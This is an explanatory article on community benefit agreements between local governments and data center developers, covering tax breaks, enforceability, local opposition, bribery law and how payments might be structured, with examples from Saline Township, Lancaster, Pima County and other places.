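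Agreements are most useful to a community that can't legally keep a data center out. Saline Township tried to refuse one and ended up in court. If it had kept fighting and lost, it might have gotten the same data center without the agreement's ban on expansion or money for emergency services.

Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centers. An agreement can make such a loss look like a gain, because a new fire station with the company's name on it is more visible than the taxes the company didn't pay. Cedar Rapids is a clear example. But this is an argument against tax breaks, and a city can make an agreement without offering them. St. Louis secured almost $16 million with no subsidies, and Lancaster's agreement contains no tax breaks.

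Even a good contract may be hard to enforce. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, told Hoplamazian that evidence on whether the agreements help is mixed, especially in smaller towns, because communities and developers rarely bargain as equals. She also warned that the money can stop if a company goes bankrupt or sells the site. Lancaster's letter of credit protects against bankruptcy, and Frederick County's agreement protects against a sale because it binds later owners, but informal gifts and promises have neither protection.

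Many local opponents want to stop the data center, not negotiate a better contract. In Pima County, union members spoke for the agreement, a coalition against the project spoke against it, and the county's supervisors approved the agreement 3 to 2. Councils can reasonably reply that people who attend meetings may not represent everyone, and that somebody has to weigh jobs and tax revenue against noise. That reply is less convincing when the agreement pays the council while the nearest households bear the noise.

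Bribery law is another reason to tie payments more closely to harm. Daniel Metzger, a lawyer at Columbia University, told Hoplamazian that bribery laws make it hard for a local government to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for approval. A fund that compensates homeowners for lost property value should be easier to defend than an amenity unrelated to the harm, such as a lazy river.

Most of the agreements last 10 to 20 years, and nobody knows what a data center will be worth by then. The Federation of American Scientists therefore advises governments not to grant tax breaks unless they can reopen negotiations after five years. Developers will resist this because lenders want to know a project's costs before they finance it. A contract could meet both needs by setting a payment formula instead of a fixed sum, so that payments rise automatically if the company adds buildings, uses more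 water or makes more noise.
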